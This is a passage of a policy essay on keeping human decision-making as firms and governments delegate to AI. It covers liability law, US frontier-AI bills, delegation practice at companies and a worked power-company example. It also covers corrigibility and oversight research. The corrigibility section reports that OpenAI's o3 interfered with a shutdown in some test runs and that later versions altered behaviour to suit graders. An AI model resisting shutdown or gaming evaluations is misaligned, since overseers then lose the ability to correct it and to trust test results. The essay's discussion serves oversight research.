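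Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A law that reserves a seat for a person achieves little if nobody qualified is left to fill it. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the makeup of coalitions as one measure of AI risk. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how each new model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already test whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

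### Making companies pay

As the earlier cost example showed, a company may delegate too much when other people bear most of the cost of its errors. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. If the company in the example paid for the whole loss every time, it would keep the person in charge until the AI system made few enough errors that replacing the person would benefit society too.

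Ordinary negligence law is weaker because the victim usually has to prove carelessness. A company could defend itself by showing that its software was as good as other companies', and that defence becomes easier to make as more companies delegate decisions to software.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software can be a defective product. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose bank wrongly refused them a loan. It also applies mainly to the makers of AI systems, and may do little to change the incentives of firms that use them.

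Strict liability fails when a loss is larger than the company's worth. Suppose a firm worth $100 million uses software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. If the law required it to carry $1 billion of insurance, a fair premium would add about $1 million a year. The insurance would pay some of the victims and give the insurer a reason to inspect the software, but the firm would still bear only about 1% of the expected harm.

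Japan's nuclear industry had this problem despite strict rules. Operators were liable without limit, whether or not they were at fault, and had to arrange ¥120 billion of cover for a plant like Fukushima Daiichi. The 2011 disaster there cost ¥23.4 trillion by the government's 2023 estimate, nearly 200 times as much, and the state had to rescue the operator.

Liability law also works poorly when harm has no single cause. If 50 banks use similar software and all stop lending in poor towns, a shopkeeper who can't get a loan may be unable to show which bank caused the harm. Courts have sometimes found a way round this. In 1980 California's Supreme Court ruled on DES, a drug made by many companies that had injured the daughters of women who took it. The daughters often couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to recover damages from the major makers in proportion to their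 market shares. But they had injuries that a court could value. If people in a country slowly forget how to run its banks without software, nobody has a specific loss to claim for.

### The US bills and the Manchester Compact

Three bills before the US Congress concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, they differ mainly in how much they would demand:

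- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. It would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, again with independent evaluators.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

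The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could help when a model causes harm its user didn't ask for, but not when a company's software harms someone by doing what the company wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a separate blueprint, warns that a principle of liability for severe harm still needs a workable legal standard.

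Only one provision comes close to addressing the argument about managers' decisions. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would keep some very important decisions with people, and slower progress could delay AI outperforming managers. But the provision wouldn't stop a bank from giving all its lending decisions to an existing model. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

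Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, is narrower. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That ability could help against an AI agent that takes powers nobody gave it. It would help much less against an agent that a thousand hospitals depended on, since shutting it down might do more harm than leaving it on.

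Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to seek an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks; independent experts should check their work; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law.

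The first aim is broad enough to cover software in a ministry or a bank. But Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, and the compact so far has no rule about which decisions people must keep. It also wouldn't be enough for AI to do what its owners want, since Robodebt did harm while working much as the government intended.

### Objections and replies

A country that reserves decisions for people may fall behind one that doesn't. Fear of this has already affected the law. Arba Kokalari, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's amendments to the AI Act, presented them as a way to keep technology companies in Europe, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US government, which opposed state laws on frontier AI, as similarly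 worried about overregulation.

The objection is weaker for decisions that can't move abroad. An American delivery platform has to follow European law when it dismisses a courier in Berlin, and so do its competitors there. The objection is stronger for goods, because a factory managed by people in Germany may have to compete with one managed by software elsewhere. Trade rules could reduce that disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in gases that damage the ozone layer with countries that hadn't joined, so they gained less by staying out. A similar rule for management decisions would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can test for a gas but can't tell from a pair of shoes whether a person or a program chose the leather.

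Companies may also only appear to obey a rule, by paying someone to sign the software's decisions without reading them. Larger fines would deter this only if companies expected an inspector to notice. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for large firms that breach its high-risk rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed $1 million per violation.

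Regulators could make it riskier for firms to comply only on paper by planting known errors among real cases, checking how long reviewers spend on each case, and asking them to explain a few decisions. These checks would require staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that mandatory assessments of new models can be only as effective as the capacity of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation allows. There are only about five frontier developers, but millions of firms could use their models, so a regulator would have to inspect a small sample, as tax authorities do, and concentrate on decisions that could do the most harm.

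Finally, keeping people in charge can do harm, as when an AI system allocates donor livers better than doctors do. The best response is to reserve fewer decisions for people. They could keep the final decision wherever a mistake would be hard to reverse, as in war, and elsewhere set the rules that software applies.

This reply makes the laws easier to defend, but much of the second premise still stands. Even if every measure in the table were in force, the retail company and all its competitors could still let software choose their prices, suppliers and strategy.

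## What organisations and AI developers can do

When the law lets a company hand a decision to software, its managers still choose how much of the decision to hand over and whether to keep the ability to take it back. The retail company never made one overall choice about this, because it bought its software one program at a time. AI developers have to choose how easily people can correct their systems and how quickly to build more capable ones.

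### Choosing what to delegate

A company can start by listing the decisions its software makes, including those that people only appear to make. If a bank's software shortlists loan applicants and a committee formally decides who gets a loan, a list based on the organisation chart would leave out the shortlisting. For each kind of decision, managers can record who or what picks the options, who can make the final decision, and how often a person changed the result in the past year.

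They can then rank the decisions by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse. Chin and colleagues also consider how soon anyone would notice. A shop's managers can tell by closing time that they ordered too much bread, but they may need years to learn that they opened branches in the wrong towns. Companies also choose strategies so rarely that AI systems have few examples to learn from. Chin and colleagues would therefore let AI set everyday operational goals, which people check before acting on them, but limit it to analysis when a board sets strategy. A board that asks an AI system to propose five strategies exceeds this limit, even if the directors choose among the five.

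Delegation can then widen in stages. According to the Peter Principle, a half-serious management rule, companies promote people until they reach a job they can't do. Chin and colleagues suggest promoting AI systems in small, reversible steps and demoting them when they do worse than whatever they replaced. Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of 11 minutes for staff, according to the company. But service got much worse in unusual cases. If Klarna had measured those separately from the start, it might have kept the assistant on routine queries and enough staff for the rest.

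A trial also has to be long enough to reveal rare mistakes. If an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a trial of 200 cases has an 82% chance of showing none. It takes about 3,000 cases to bring that chance down to 5%. A company that makes a certain kind of decision only 200 times a year would need 15 years for a trial that long, so it should keep a person in charge of those decisions if one mistake could kill someone.

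### Reviewing decisions and practising without the system

In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. Many Koreans thought the promotion's slogan, which an AI tool had allegedly written, mocked the democracy movement. The company's chief executive lost their job. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Adding an eighth reviewer would probably not have helped, but requiring one person to check the final version against a calendar of sensitive dates might have.

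Reviewers need facts that don't come from the system they are checking, and enough time to use them. In some cases, a company can also ask them to record their own decision before they see the software's. If a careful review takes 15 minutes and there are 40 cases a day, the company needs ten hours of reviewers' time daily. It should subtract the cost of that time when it estimates the software's savings.

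To take a decision back, people must also be able to make it without the system, and the surest way to check is to have them try. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. A company can switch off its purchasing software for a day and see how many orders its staff can handle.

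How people use AI day to day also affects their skills. In a 2025 study by Randazzo and colleagues, cited by Chin and colleagues, management consultants who used AI for selected parts of a job and kept the judgement for themselves improved their professional skills. Those who left both the analysis and the judgement to AI gained no new skills.

Moon and Boudreaux propose "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces people's influence over decisions, for example by controlling the agenda. A company could repeat these evaluations every year, because a series of small changes may not worry anyone until someone considers them together.

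Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it requires people with the right expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and somewhere to deliberate. The test result should be a number where possible. For example, if a company's staff can process 300 of its usual 1,000 daily orders without the software, the company can restore 30% of the work immediately. That may be enough for a week if staff know which 300 orders matter most.

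### Five decisions at a power company

Suppose a regional power company is considering using AI for five decisions. Before delegating any of them, it writes down the condition under which it would take each decision back from the AI, because nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result.

| Decision | What the AI system does | When people take it back |
|---|---|---|
| How much electricity to buy for tomorrow | Buys it without review, up to a spending limit | Its forecasts are worse than a simple formula's for a month |
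| Which equipment to inspect first | Proposes a schedule for engineers to approve | Inspections that engineers choose themselves find clearly more faults |
| Whether to disconnect a household that hasn't paid | Collects the records, and a person decides | It omits a medical need once, or staff miss more than one in ten planted errors |
| Which districts lose power first in a shortage | Applies a published order that people have chosen | It departs from the order once, or staff need more than 20 minutes to do the job by hand |
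| Whether to remove manual switches from substations | Estimates the savings, and the board decides | An outside engineer finds that it left out an important cost |

Buying electricity is the easiest to delegate. A bad forecast costs money, but the company finds out the next day and can return to the formula overnight.

A bad inspection schedule may not cause a failure for months, so the engineers choose one inspection in ten themselves for comparison. If they make 100 such inspections in a year and find faults in 15, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. To detect a small difference, the company would need several years of results or more of these inspections each year.

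Disconnecting a household could kill someone who depends on an oxygen machine, so the staff phone the household and check the register of medical needs before they open the AI system's summary.

In a shortage, the power company may have to cut off some districts within minutes to prevent a wider blackout. People can't debate the order then, so they settle it in advance. The time limit for doing the job by hand matters even if the software has never made a mistake. If the staff take too long in a drill, the company gives them back some routine switching until they are fast enough again.

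Removing the manual switches could make it impossible to take back control of the network in an emergency. The Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand because their substations had manual controls. The company should therefore rank this decision near the top of its list, even though it involves only a small saving on maintenance.

### What the largest companies say about the risk

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the MIT FutureTech group behind the survey of 272 experts, examines what large companies say about AI risks. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched relevant passages for any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the result for each company. The researchers also emailed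 the companies whose addresses they could find, and 16 replied.

Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged loss of human agency, which includes giving key decisions to AI, as an AI risk. All four were in the information sector (software, media and telecommunications). Discrimination was acknowledged by 41 companies, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk. None of the 100 smaller companies in the sample mentioned loss of agency, so Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.4% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge it (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.1%).

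Companies may take precautions that they don't report publicly. A bank, for example, might practise lending without software and never mention it in a report. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely explained which risk it addressed. The study also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew the sample. Most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier.

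Still, the experts in the earlier survey rated how responsible companies that use AI are for addressing this risk at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and investors and regulators can't tell from the public record which companies are addressing it. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and say which risk each safeguard addresses. They cite evidence that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain made them report emissions. But emissions are much easier to measure than human agency.

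### Training AI to accept correction

Developers can influence whether people are able to correct an AI system at all. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people change its instructions, retrain it or switch it off, even if this stops it from finishing a task. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues showed that a machine can have a reason to accept being switched off if it is unsure what its owner wants.

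Suppose a purchasing agent thinks a contract has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the agent's owner and a 40% chance of costing the owner 10. Signing at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4). If the agent lets the owner decide and the owner always judges correctly, the average rises to 6, because the owner rejects the bad contracts. If the owner judges correctly only with probability p, the average is 10p − 4, which is better than signing at once only if p is above 60%.

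This reason for accepting correction is therefore weakest if AI comes to decide much better than people, which is the argument's first premise. Developers may need to build systems that accept correction even when the systems calculate that the person is wrong. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude takes this approach. It allows Claude to object openly, but not to resist correction by lying or sabotage.

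Training doesn't always produce this result. In 2025 Palisade Research had AI models solve maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. The test was artificial and the model is now old. It may also have interfered only because its training rewarded finishing tasks, but that would still be a problem for a company trying to stop an agent halfway through a purchase. Good results in such tests would not be conclusive either, because the later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader wanted.

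### Helping people check AI's work

People can correct a system only if they notice its mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in computer code. People who reviewed code with its help did better than those without it 60% of the time. The same year, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story. Human judges who could not read the full story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the AI models' arguments.

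Both results suggest that people can oversee work they couldn't easily check alone. But the questions about the story had known answers, and the models could quote the text as evidence. No text contains the right answer to whether a company should close a factory. The judges would also learn little from a debate in which both models left out the same important fact.

### Slowing development

In September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not responding to a particular incident. Amodei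 called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

The six-week delay may have very little effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The six weeks could still help with security and alignment, which the forecast doesn't measure.

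Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, if the wait took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. The 14-day wait would delay that automation by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

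Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay would be short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm its very uncertain estimates.

A few extra months would help only organisations that used them to prepare. The power company might fit in one more drill, but it could not train a new generation of engineers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

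Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it for the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not occasional decisions by individual companies.

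### What they can't do alone

The same pressure affects companies that use AI. In the earlier cost example, the AI system cost the company 41 per decision, including its errors. Having a person check one decision in ten, at 50 per check, would add an average of 5 per decision. If reviewers caught half the errors in the cases they checked, the company would save 2 per decision and society as a whole would save 10. The checks would save society more than they cost, but they would leave the company 3 worse off per decision, and a rival that skipped them could charge less.

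A system that accepts correction also doesn't help if nobody corrects it. OpenAI's leaders let its tests resume after the outage in July 2026 without knowing how much the agents had been communicating. Or people may know about a problem and do nothing, as officials did with Robodebt. If a casino owner profits from software that targets addicts, the software's obedience protects the owner rather than the gamblers.

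A company can also pass a test of whether it could return decisions to people, even if society could not do so across many companies at once. Suppose 50 power companies each plan to call on the same 200 retired engineers if their software fails. Any one of them could probably hire the 30 it needs. But if a fault in a shared AI model hit all 50 in the same week, there would be only four engineers for each company.
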